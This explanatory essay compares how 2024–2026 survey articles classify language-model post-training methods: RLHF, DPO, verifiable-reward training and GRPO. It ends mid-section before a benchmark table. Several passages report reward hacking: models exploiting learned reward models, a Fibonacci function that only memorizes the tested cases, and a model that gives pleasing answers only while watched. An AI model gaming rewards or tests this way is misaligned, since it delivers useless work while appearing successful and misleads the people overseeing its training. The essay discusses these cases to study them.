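# How surveys of language-model post-training changed after reasoning models

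## Post-training before and after reasoning models

Post-training is all the training that a language model receives after pretraining. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it has only been trained to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with a list of similar questions, because web pages contain both. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant or a programming tool.

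Most post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. From 2022 to 2024, the training that followed was mainly preference learning, which uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In 2025, many developers added large amounts of training on problems whose answers a computer program can check. This training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

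Before reasoning models, survey articles, the long reviews that sort a field's papers into categories, treated post-training mostly as a matter of human preferences. The surveys of 2025 also had to cover the new training used for reasoning models, and they disagree on whether to class it as alignment or as a way to make models more capable. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the methods work, because the methods share more techniques than their names suggest.

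### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard recipe after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps and named the result InstructGPT. They argued that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

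A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

Then came the reward model. Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so the contractors now ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On such pairs the researchers trained a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The training rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

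P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The scores therefore predict labelers' choices and reflect their disagreements. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step the language model trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general algorithm from 2017. Leaving aside an optional extra term, they maximized this quantity:

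r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from the model produced by the demonstration step. The second term penalizes the model in training for drifting away from π₀, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Papers usually call this term the KL penalty because its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

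The penalty is there because the reward model predicts labelers' preferences well only for answers like those in its training data. A language model trained heavily to maximize the predicted reward can produce odd answers that score highly but that no labeler would like. Keeping the language model close to the starting model keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, and also keeps them varied.

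The InstructGPT recipe worked well enough that post-training followed its pattern for years. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

It was also awkward to run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, called it complex and often unstable and proposed a shortcut, now known as DPO. They started from a known mathematical fact about the objective above. For any reward, the best possible model has an exact formula: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula also works backwards. Given a trained model and its starting model, one can calculate the reward for which the trained model would be the best possible:

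implied reward = β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Another term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. This removes the need to fit a reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues put the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the language model itself to predict which answer people had preferred.

DPO leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, so the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. It still uses preference pairs and still limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this limit is now part of the loss, which compares the model being trained with the starting model. When *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO on an openly published family of models, PPO took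 roughly 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one.

### Rewards from a program

RLHF and DPO both depend on a person, or a model standing in for one, to compare answers, but some tasks need no such judge. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost with a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. Explanations vary in clarity and completeness, and there is no final list of right ones. The sum is 77, so a few lines of code can extract the last number from the model's answer and check it.

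Such a program is called a verifier. For programming tasks, it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

Lambert and colleagues gave the approach its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their definition is short. They took the RLHF objective, with its drift penalty, and replaced the learned reward model with a verification function:

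v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

They set α to 10 and used PPO, as Ouyang's team had done. The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". Instruction following, at least where a program could check it, was therefore among the first things anyone trained under the name RLVR. This is easy to overlook because most later discussion of RLVR is about mathematics and code.

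According to Lambert, the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The name did not quite fit. A mathematics problem may have one true answer, but many different programs can pass the same tests, and many different texts can satisfy a request for three paragraphs. In each case, a program can check the result. The idea was not new in 2024. Researchers had been training language models on the correctness of their answers since at least 2022, though on a smaller scale or with some loss of the models' other abilities.

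DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company's first widely used reasoning model, describes two rewards of this sort. The accuracy reward depends on the final answer. For mathematics, the model must put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a rule-based verifier can check it. For programming contests, the verifier compiles the code and runs it against test cases. The format reward depends only on whether the model places its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, apart from the answer. The two rewards have equal weight. Neither depends on the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by a muddled argument earns as much as one reached by a sound argument.

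DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models during large-scale training. The language model found ways to score highly without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to fix each flaw would have taken more computing and complicated the pipeline.

### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 for solving a problem is more informative when the model usually fails at that problem than when it nearly always succeeds. Reinforcement-learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward, from each reward. The difference is called the advantage. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, an extra neural network that is typically about as large as the language model and has to be trained alongside it.

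Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the value model. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers the prime-number question four times and gets 77 once. A verifier gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong answers somewhat less probable. PPO's limits on the size of each update and a drift penalty still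 apply.

Adding a format reward changes nothing here if all four answers have the right layout. The rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, the mean rises by one, and the advantages stay as they were. The number of correct answers does matter:

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
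| 0 or 4 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their scores equal the group's mean and the model learns nothing from them. This affects which problems developers choose. In *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert lists seven projects in which developers test problems beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

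GRPO and RLVR often appear together, but each can be used without the other. GRPO is a method for turning rewards into updates, while RLVR means training on rewards that come from verifiers. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO with a learned reward model, although they trained that model on labels obtained by checking answers. Tülu 3 ran RLVR with PPO. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with verifiers and, later in training, also with reward models fitted to preferences.

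### September 2024 to January 2025

The shift to reasoning models took about four months. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI did not say where the rewards came from.

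Tülu 3 followed in November 2024. It introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and came with public code and data. The gains from RLVR were modest. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5%, did not improve on that test.

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 changed the field's habits. DeepSeek had also trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on demonstrations. The rewards came from simple rules for accuracy and format. Training raised the model's accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Anyone could download the resulting model and read how DeepSeek had made it, neither of which was true of o1.

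Later accounts tend to treat o1 and R1 as two examples of one method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) names both as milestones of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). R1's published report supports this description, but applying it to o1 is a plausible guess that OpenAI's announcement neither confirms nor rules out.

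Developers still use preference learning to train reasoning models. Lambert notes that these models are trained with large amounts of RLHF, and DeepSeek-R1 went through a late stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The order of the stages changed, and so did the share of effort that went to each kind of training.

### Two senses of "alignment"

Surveys of language models mostly use "alignment" to mean that a model's answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and that people prefer them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, present RLHF and DPO as methods for human alignment, and describe the newer training as aiming "not merely to align behavior but to incentivize reasoning itself".

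In the other, stricter sense, a model is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Pleasing answers are evidence of this, but a model could produce them for other reasons and stop when circumstances change.

Both senses already appear in the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues aim to train models that act as users intend. For practical purposes, they judge whether the models are helpful, honest and harmless, with labelers' preferences as the main measure.

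The researchers acknowledged that their tests did not fully match their aims. The labelers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could determine, so the researchers measured whether the statements were true. When a user asked for something harmful, labelers prioritized helpfulness in the training data but harmlessness in the final evaluation. By the researchers' own account, the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the labelers and themselves.

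Verifiers can also reward a model for an answer that misses the intention behind a request. One programming example in Lambert's chapter is a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, with tests on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only stored those three results would pass every test and earn the full reward, but it would be useless to the person who asked.

Capability concerns which tasks a model can do and how hard they can be, while alignment, in either sense, concerns what the model does with the abilities it has. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding assistant. It should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but when it writes code it should draw on the rarer, better examples in its training data. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, and post-training selects which part of it the model uses.

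People do not always prefer the answers of a more capable model. When OpenAI had people compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, they favoured o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o on reasoning benchmarks.

Whether RLVR counts as alignment depends largely on which sense of "alignment" is used. If alignment means fitting human preferences, RLVR falls outside it almost by definition, since a verifier contains no preference data. In the stricter sense, the question is open, and answering it requires looking at what the trained models do. Two authors can therefore disagree over whether RLVR is an alignment technique without disagreeing about any fact.

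### Why the chapter plan matters

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers and practitioners "a clear roadmap" with five branches: pre-training, alignment, RLVR, datasets and benchmarks, and open-source frameworks. In a table comparing it with earlier surveys, Liu, Yang and colleagues mark three of them "Alignment only" and count this as a gap in coverage.

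A survey organized this way teaches students that alignment and RLVR are separate branches of the field. That isn't false, but sorting the same papers by algorithm would put RLHF with PPO next to RLVR with PPO, and students would see them as one method with two sources of reward. Lambert's lecture treats the clean split between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device that is rare in practice, because developers now mix several kinds of reward.

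The placement also affects which problems a reader looks for. Over-optimization, where training increases a model's reward at the expense of everything else, is a familiar topic in writing on RLHF, and the drift penalty exists largely to prevent it. Lambert and colleagues also ran into it with verifiers, though a reader could easily take it for a fault of learned reward models. When the team weakened the penalty and let the model drift further, its average score across all their tests usually fell. Many later math projects dropped the penalty anyway, on the grounds that verifiable rewards resist over-optimization, and some developers who train models for long tasks with tools have since brought it back to keep training stable.

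## Where the 2025 surveys place preference learning

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues published *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in December 2023, almost a year before Lambert's team introduced the name RLVR. The survey's central chapters follow the steps of RLHF: the kinds of feedback people can give, how to collect it, how to fit a reward model to it, and how to train a system using that model. The survey covers robots and game-playing programs as well as language models.

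Kaufmann's team defined RLHF as reinforcement learning that uses human judgments in place of the usual hand-written reward function. A verifier is a hand-written reward function, so under this definition RLVR belongs to the older approach that RLHF was meant to improve on, and a survey of RLHF had no reason to include it.

Two surveys from 2024 were narrower and covered only language models. Chaudhari and colleagues devoted much of *RLHF Deciphered* to the reward model. The survey now called *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), first appeared as *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, with the subtitle "RLHF, RLAIF, PPO, DPO and More". In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF. The survey grouped the literature under four topics, all concerned with learning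 from preferences: reward models, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization.

### How one survey changed its title

Wang and colleagues later rewrote their survey under the same public record, so its versions show how one group of authors reorganized the subject.

The survey's first version dates from 23 July 2024. Its abstract began with the problem that training data of mixed quality can lead a model to produce undesired responses, and presented the methods as ways to align models with human expectations. By 2026 the survey had its present title, which drops "alignment" and adds "reinforcement learning" and "post-training".

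Two abstracts have appeared under the new title. In what seems to be the earlier one, Wang and colleagues write that models "can still produce harmful or misaligned outputs" after supervised fine-tuning. They list RLHF and RLVR among the methods that researchers have proposed in response. The list of methods had grown by then, but the stated problem was still misalignment.

In the paper's own abstract, Wang and colleagues add a second problem, writing that models can produce harmful and misaligned outputs "or struggle in domains like math and coding". The introduction then gives each family of methods a different purpose. Developers use RLHF because supervised fine-tuning does not guarantee alignment with human values. They use RLVR to build reasoning ability, since a program can check answers in mathematics and code.

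The survey's grouping of algorithms also changed. The abstract that seems earlier describes RLHF and RLVR together as approaches built on PPO, GRPO, DPO and other algorithms. The abstract in the paper gives DPO as an example of RLHF, and PPO and GRPO as examples of RLVR. This division oversimplifies, since Ouyang's team used PPO for RLHF and the survey's own second chapter explains PPO under RLHF.

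The chapter plan reflects the shift toward RLVR. After a background chapter, three chapters on these newer methods run from page 17 to page 52. They cover how to choose problems, how to generate and select answers, and how strongly each answer should change the model. Two chapters on preference learning follow, from page 52 to page 70. RLVR therefore gets 35 pages and preference learning 18, in a main text of about 73.

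Preference learning was the subject of the whole original survey and takes up about a quarter of the longer, rewritten one. RLHF, RLAIF and DPO, three of the four methods in the original subtitle, still have their own sections. Most of the space goes to DPO and its relatives. Methods that train on a fixed set of answers take up 12 pages, while the section headed "RLHF" is less than a page long, although the background chapter includes four pages on the algorithms behind RLHF.

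### Surveys of post-training as a whole

Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues wrote *LLM Post-Training* (2025) in February, soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1. They divided the field into fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test-time scaling. Test-time scaling means using more computation when the model answers, for example by having it explore several lines of reasoning. Much of it involves no further training, so their definition of "post-training" is somewhat broader than usual.

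Kumar and colleagues classify RLHF and RLAIF as reinforcement learning methods, in the same division as DeepSeek-R1 and GRPO. Alignment is not one of their three divisions. They discuss it mainly as a goal of post-training in general, alongside better reasoning and factual accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues made room for R1 in their plan, but their general account of reinforcement learning still reads as if preferences were the usual source of reward. They call the feedback "sparse, subjective, and delayed" and write that it relies on heuristic evaluations and user preferences more than on clear measures of performance. That describes RLHF well but doesn't fit a unit test, which gives a clear result, though that result also comes only at the end of an answer.

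A month later, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, separated methods that Kumar's team had grouped together, using five divisions: fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. The alignment chapter consists of RLHF, RLAIF and DPO. The reasoning chapter covers methods by which a model revises its own answers, then reinforcement learning for reasoning. The survey's subtitle, *Surveying Techniques from Alignment to Reasoning*, presents alignment and reasoning as successive periods, and its history runs from ChatGPT to DeepSeek-R1.

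The alignment chapter starts on page 17 and runs about eight pages. The reasoning chapter follows on page 25 and runs about six. Neither dominates the 57-page main text. The chapter on efficiency, which covers making models smaller and adapting them with fewer resources, is as long as the one on alignment.

Elsewhere, the same survey separates alignment from reasoning less firmly. Before the methods chapters, Tie and colleagues present the mathematics of RLHF, DPO and GRPO as parts of a common foundation. Reinforcement learning then appears in both the alignment and reasoning chapters, as well as in the fine-tuning chapter, which ends with a short section on "reinforcement fine-tuning".

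### Surveys of reasoning models

Preference learning gets much less space in surveys of reasoning models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews many groups' attempts to reproduce R1's results with public materials. DeepSeek had released the model without its training data or full settings.

The review, from May 2025, has two main chapters, one on supervised fine-tuning, which takes about five pages, and one on RLVR, which takes about twelve, half of the main text. Preference optimization gets less than a page in a later chapter called "More Directions", under alternative ways to improve reasoning.

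Zhang, Deng and colleagues say their review generally follows the training process of DeepSeek-R1. That process also included a late stage with reward models fitted to preferences, but the review has no chapter on it. The likely reason is that the reproduction projects it covers were trying to match R1's scores in mathematics and programming, and did little work on helpfulness or tone. The review's list of nine datasets for supervised fine-tuning suggests the same priority, since only two, one of them DeepSeek's own, contain any material outside reasoning tasks, such as writing or role-play.

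Even the short passage on preference optimization has little to do with human preferences. Light-R1, one of the projects it covers, used DPO as its last training stage. The preferred answers were verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected ones were failed attempts by Light-R1's own model at the same problems. RedStar also built its pairs from a rule that gave 1 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise.

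In these cases a program picked the better answer, and DPO trained the model on that choice. Developers were drawn to DPO because it required less compute. RedStar's developers found it more effective than PPO for reasoning, while another group found it slightly less effective. This work belongs with preference learning if sorted by algorithm, but is closer to RLVR if sorted by the source of the judgment.

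A much larger review from September 2025, by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, has no separate section on preference learning. It covers reinforcement learning for large reasoning models, with main chapters on the components of training, open problems, training resources, applications and future directions. RLHF and DPO appear in the introduction, as the main methods of the preceding years, and in a timeline that places RLVR after them.

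In its section on "generative rewards", the chapter on components covers some of the work that preference learning used to do. These rewards come from a model that writes out an assessment of an answer. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues recommend them for creative and open-ended tasks, where no program can check the result. Some of the models they describe choose between pairs of answers, as labelers do in RLHF, and others judge an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

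Preference methods also appear in the survey's list of 27 open models trained with reinforcement learning. The algorithm column includes "mixed preference optimization" for three of them, all of which process images as well as text. The lack of a chapter on preference methods therefore doesn't mean that developers had stopped using them.

### Surveys of reinforcement learning for language models

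Because its subject is reinforcement learning in general, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, July 2025) covers both kinds of reward in a single chapter on techniques. The chapter begins with two objectives, matching human values and preferences and improving reasoning. Four of its ten sections concern preferences or values: RLHF, RLAIF, Constitutional AI (in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles) and DPO. The other six concern reasoning and problem solving.

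None of the six sections has RLVR as its heading. The closest is "outcome-based reinforcement learning", in which the model is rewarded only if its final answer is correct. The section on "verifier-guided" training is a weaker match despite its name, because the verifier there is mainly a second model that learns to judge answers, not a program.

Srivastava and Aggarwal also describe RLVR inconsistently. They call it a form of outcome-based training in the abstract, but in the introduction they say it gives "step-wise feedback on reasoning processes", which would mean scoring each step as well as the answer. Eight months after the name appeared, specialists writing a survey still had not settled what it covered.

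Liu and colleagues organized their September 2025 survey by the order in which developers train a model. One chapter covers both pretraining and alignment, and the next covers reasoning. The subsection on classic alignment methods, including RLHF and DPO, is about a page long. They say they give "only a brief overview" because comprehensive surveys of these methods already exist. RLVR has its own chapter, which includes sections on experimental findings and new algorithms and also covers images, adaptive thinking and agents.

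A longer discussion of new reward models follows the short subsection, and here the two chapters start to overlap. Some recent reward models generate reasoning before a score, and one team that Liu and colleagues cite used verifiable rewards to train such a model. AutoRule instead extracts explicit rules from people's preferences, checks whether new answers satisfy them, and uses the result alongside an ordinary reward model's score. Liu and colleagues place both projects under alignment, though each combines preference data or reward modeling with the kind of checking described in their next chapter.

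### The plans side by side

The table gives page shares where the contents pages allow a reasonable count. Each count runs from a chapter's first page to the first page of the next, so it may be off by a page.

| Survey | Date | Top-level divisions | Where preference learning sits | Where RLVR sits | Rough share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Dec 2023 | Feedback, label collection, reward models, policy learning | The whole survey | Absent | All; none |
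| Wang and colleagues, first version | July 2024 | Reward models, feedback, reinforcement learning, optimization | The whole survey | Absent | All; none |
| Kumar and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, test-time scaling | Within reinforcement learning | Within reinforcement learning | One shared division |
| Tie and colleagues | March 2025 | Fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, integration and adaptation | Alignment chapter | Reasoning chapter | 8 of 57 pages; 6 of 57 for all of reasoning |
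| Zhang, Deng and colleagues | May 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, more directions | Part of a section in "More Directions" | Its own chapter | Under 1 of 24 pages; 12 of 24 |
| Srivastava and Aggarwal | July 2025 | Algorithms, techniques, applications, comparison, challenges | First part of the techniques chapter | Among the reasoning methods in the same chapter | 4 of 10 sections; 6 of 10 for all of reasoning |
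| Zhang, Zuo and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Components, open problems, resources, applications, future directions | No chapter or section | Throughout | Scattered mentions; most of the survey |
| Liu and colleagues | Sept 2025 | Pretraining and alignment, reasoning, datasets, frameworks | A subsection on alignment, then one on reward models | Its own chapter | About 1 page for the classic methods; a full chapter |
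| Wang and colleagues, rewritten | By 2026 | Background, three chapters on RLVR, two on preference learning | The last two methods chapters | The first three methods chapters | 18 of 73 pages; 35 of 73 |

The 2025 surveys' coverage of preference learning depends more on their subject than on their date. Authors writing about reasoning models omit it or mention it briefly, while authors writing about post-training as a whole give it substantial space. Its share therefore does not fall steadily with time. It is almost nothing in May 2025, considerable in July, and a quarter of the text in the rewritten survey by Wang and colleagues. However, no 2025 survey in the table still treats preference learning as the whole of post-training.

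Within one survey, page counts are a fair guide to how much attention a topic received. Comparing raw counts across surveys is riskier because the surveys differ in length. Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey is 24 dense pages, and the rewritten survey by Wang and colleagues is about three times as long, excluding references.

The result also depends on what one counts. In the survey by Tie and colleagues, alignment takes eight pages and reasoning takes six, but about two of those six concern models that revise their own answers. Alignment is about twice as long as the part on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The count is even more ambiguous in the survey by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues. Its "Verifiable Rewards" section takes about three of 64 pages, but much of the remaining text discusses algorithms, data and applications for models trained on such rewards.

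A topic may also have a small share of the general surveys because it now has surveys of its own. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for being brief, and a survey devoted entirely to DPO did appear in 2025. Research on preferences could therefore have grown in 2025 while its share of the general surveys shrank. Page counts also don't measure how much computation or data developers use for each kind of training. Surveys describe published papers, and a large number of the new papers after R1 were about RLVR.

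Lambert's online book on RLHF shows the same change, although its subject is still learning from human feedback. During 2026, Lambert moved the reasoning chapter, which contains the account of RLVR, from chapter 14 to chapter 7, so someone reading the book in order now reaches verifiable rewards much sooner.

### What the surveys call one another

Surveys usually include a section on earlier surveys, partly to explain why the field needs another. These sections contain some of the clearest statements about what counts as alignment, but they also give authors an incentive to find gaps in the earlier work.

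In February 2025, Kumar and colleagues published a comprehensive review of post-training methods. They criticized many earlier surveys for covering RLHF, RLAIF and DPO but overlooking fine-tuning, scaling and benchmarks. A month later, Tie and colleagues called their own survey the first comprehensive survey of post-trained models. Liu and colleagues compared their survey with six earlier ones on five criteria. They judged that theirs met all five and that none of the earlier surveys covered a model's whole training.

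The survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal received two different labels within the same month. Liu and colleagues marked its coverage as "Alignment + Reasoning". Zhang, Zuo and colleagues described it as "primarily focused on alignment rather than reasoning capabilities", and named RLHF, RLAIF and DPO as its main methods.

Six of the ten sections on techniques in Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey deal with reasoning, which supports Liu and colleagues' description of it. Calling it a survey of alignment misdescribes the contents, though someone who read little beyond the introduction could reasonably do so. Srivastava and Aggarwal open with the difficulty of making models reflect human values and intentions, introduce reinforcement learning as a way to address it, and count improved reasoning among the gains that reinforcement learning has brought to "AI alignment research".

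Zhang, Zuo and colleagues also seem to understate how much the review of R1 reproductions focuses on reinforcement learning. They group it with surveys that treat reinforcement learning as only one of many reasoning strategies, but half of the review is a chapter on RLVR.

Liu and colleagues labelled the surveys by Kaufmann's and Chaudhari's teams, among others, "Alignment only", and faulted such surveys for concentrating on reward models and overlooking newer approaches. But Kaufmann's team was writing in 2023, before RLVR had a name and before R1 made it popular, so they could hardly have covered it. Their survey also deals with teaching robots and game-playing programs from human feedback, so few people would say it is only about language-model alignment.

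In this use, "alignment" has come to mean a group of methods, roughly RLHF and its descendants, rather than an aim that different methods might serve.

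## The view that verifiable rewards train capability, not alignment

Surveys that use "alignment" to mean RLHF and its descendants need a different label for RLVR. Most of the surveys from 2025 class it as training for reasoning, which they treat as a capability.

Zhang and colleagues state this view most fully in their survey of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. They first cite the board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as evidence that a narrow, well-specified reward can produce superhuman skill. With language models, developers used reinforcement learning first for alignment, then to train problem solving in o1 and R1. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning as "a capability that can be explicitly trained and scaled". They see this training as a source of progress separate from larger models and more pretraining data, and as a promising route to artificial superintelligence.

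According to the paper, R1's developers showed that reinforcement learning can produce sophisticated reasoning in a base model "prior to subsequent alignment stages". The caption of the paper's timeline also separates capability from alignment, and credits RLVR with improving a model's capacity to solve complex tasks. The timeline itself separates them less clearly, because its only scale is "task solving capacity" and RLHF and DPO also appear on it.

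Srivastava and Aggarwal sort the applications of reinforcement learning along two axes, alignment and capability. They conclude that RLHF is still the dominant method for alignment, while RLVR and similar methods improve reasoning. Liu and colleagues divide the work by phase, with alignment first and "reinforced reasoning" after it, but they hold the view less strictly, since they say they will also discuss how verifiable rewards contribute to alignment. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists RLHF and reasoning models as separate topics, and its suggested reading path for people interested in language models goes from "language-model alignment" to "reasoning-oriented RL".

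### Different goals and different rewards

The simplest argument for the view is that developers use the two methods for different things. A company that trains a model on competition mathematics wants it to solve harder problems. It isn't trying to change the model's manners or values, and a correct solution would get the same score from a verifier even if it were rude.

Capability and alignment training also get their rewards from different sources. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities are "inherently subjective and challenging to quantify", unlike the result of a sum or a unit test. Zhang and colleagues also cite the reward hacking DeepSeek encountered with learned reward models.

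Both differences are real, but the first concerns only what developers intend, which doesn't show what else the training changes. Knowing only that a model practised mathematics isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a dangerous request. Even Zhang and colleagues' phrase "not merely to align behavior" is consistent with training that also aligns behavior.

The second difference is smaller than it looks, because people still choose the problems and write the answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who rewrote their survey.) The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the answer key listed 12.8, so the verifier rewarded 12.8 instead of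 the more accurate 12.7. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in about 58% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in about 6%.

In this case the error did no visible harm. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 74.8% after training with the wrong key and 73.4% with the right one. Still, a verifier checks answers against a key that can be wrong.

Those who hold the capability view also disagree about how well these rewards resist exploitation. Zhang and colleagues describe rule-based rewards as resistant to manipulation, while Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that models may exploit gaps in programming tests, as in the example of the memorized Fibonacci function.

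### Verifier's law

Zhang and colleagues also rely on Verifier's law, a principle from a blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. In their wording, the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. They name four properties that make a task suitable: a clear right answer, a fast automatic check, the ability to check many attempts, and a reward that closely tracks correctness. Competition mathematics and programming have all four, and their solutions are easy to check even though the problems are hard to solve.

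In the experiment with the sail problem, the model wrote 1,024 answers at every training step, or about two million answers to one question over 2,000 steps. A learned reward model could score that many, but the language model would then have two million chances to produce an answer that the reward model overrates.

Verifier's law gives the capability view a practical basis. Developers can write a program to check a sum, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a model has good values. By this argument, RLVR will make models better at mathematics and code, and developers will have to use preference learning for the rest.

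The trouble is that "the rest" includes many capabilities. Zhang and colleagues' own examples of tasks that are hard to verify are open-ended question answering and free-form writing. Writing a clear essay is a skill, whatever method developers use to train it. Some parts of doing what a user wants, meanwhile, are easy to check. The distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks therefore cuts across the distinction between capability and alignment:

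| | A program can check it | A program can't easily check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly capability | Adding the prime numbers below 20 | Explaining opportunity cost clearly |
| Mainly alignment | Keeping to the three paragraphs a user asked for | Working out what a user meant by a vague request |

The lower left cell is debatable, since following an instruction takes some skill as well as a disposition to comply. But tasks of this kind made up half of the first dataset used under the name RLVR.

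"Law" is also a strong word for a rule of thumb. Verifiability has no unit, so nobody can test whether ease of training is proportional to it. Other things clearly affect training too. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, using the same kind of automatic check. Training on 12 of them raised the model's MATH500 score from 36% to between 64% and 74%, but the other two raised it to only 54% and 45%. One of those two had a wrong answer in the key that the model almost never produced, and the other was too difficult, so the model almost never earned a reward on either, however easy its answers were to check.

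The law is plausible on a modest reading. If it holds, a model's performance on checkable tasks will tend to improve faster than qualities that only people can judge. This is a useful prediction about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks leaves the other qualities unchanged.

### What the benchmarks can show

Liu and colleagues open their survey by saying that language models often miss what people want or produce unsafe answers, and that they still reason poorly. They present reinforcement learning as a response to both problems. To show its effect, they compare models trained with reinforcement learning against baselines on six benchmarks. Their scores are below, in percent.

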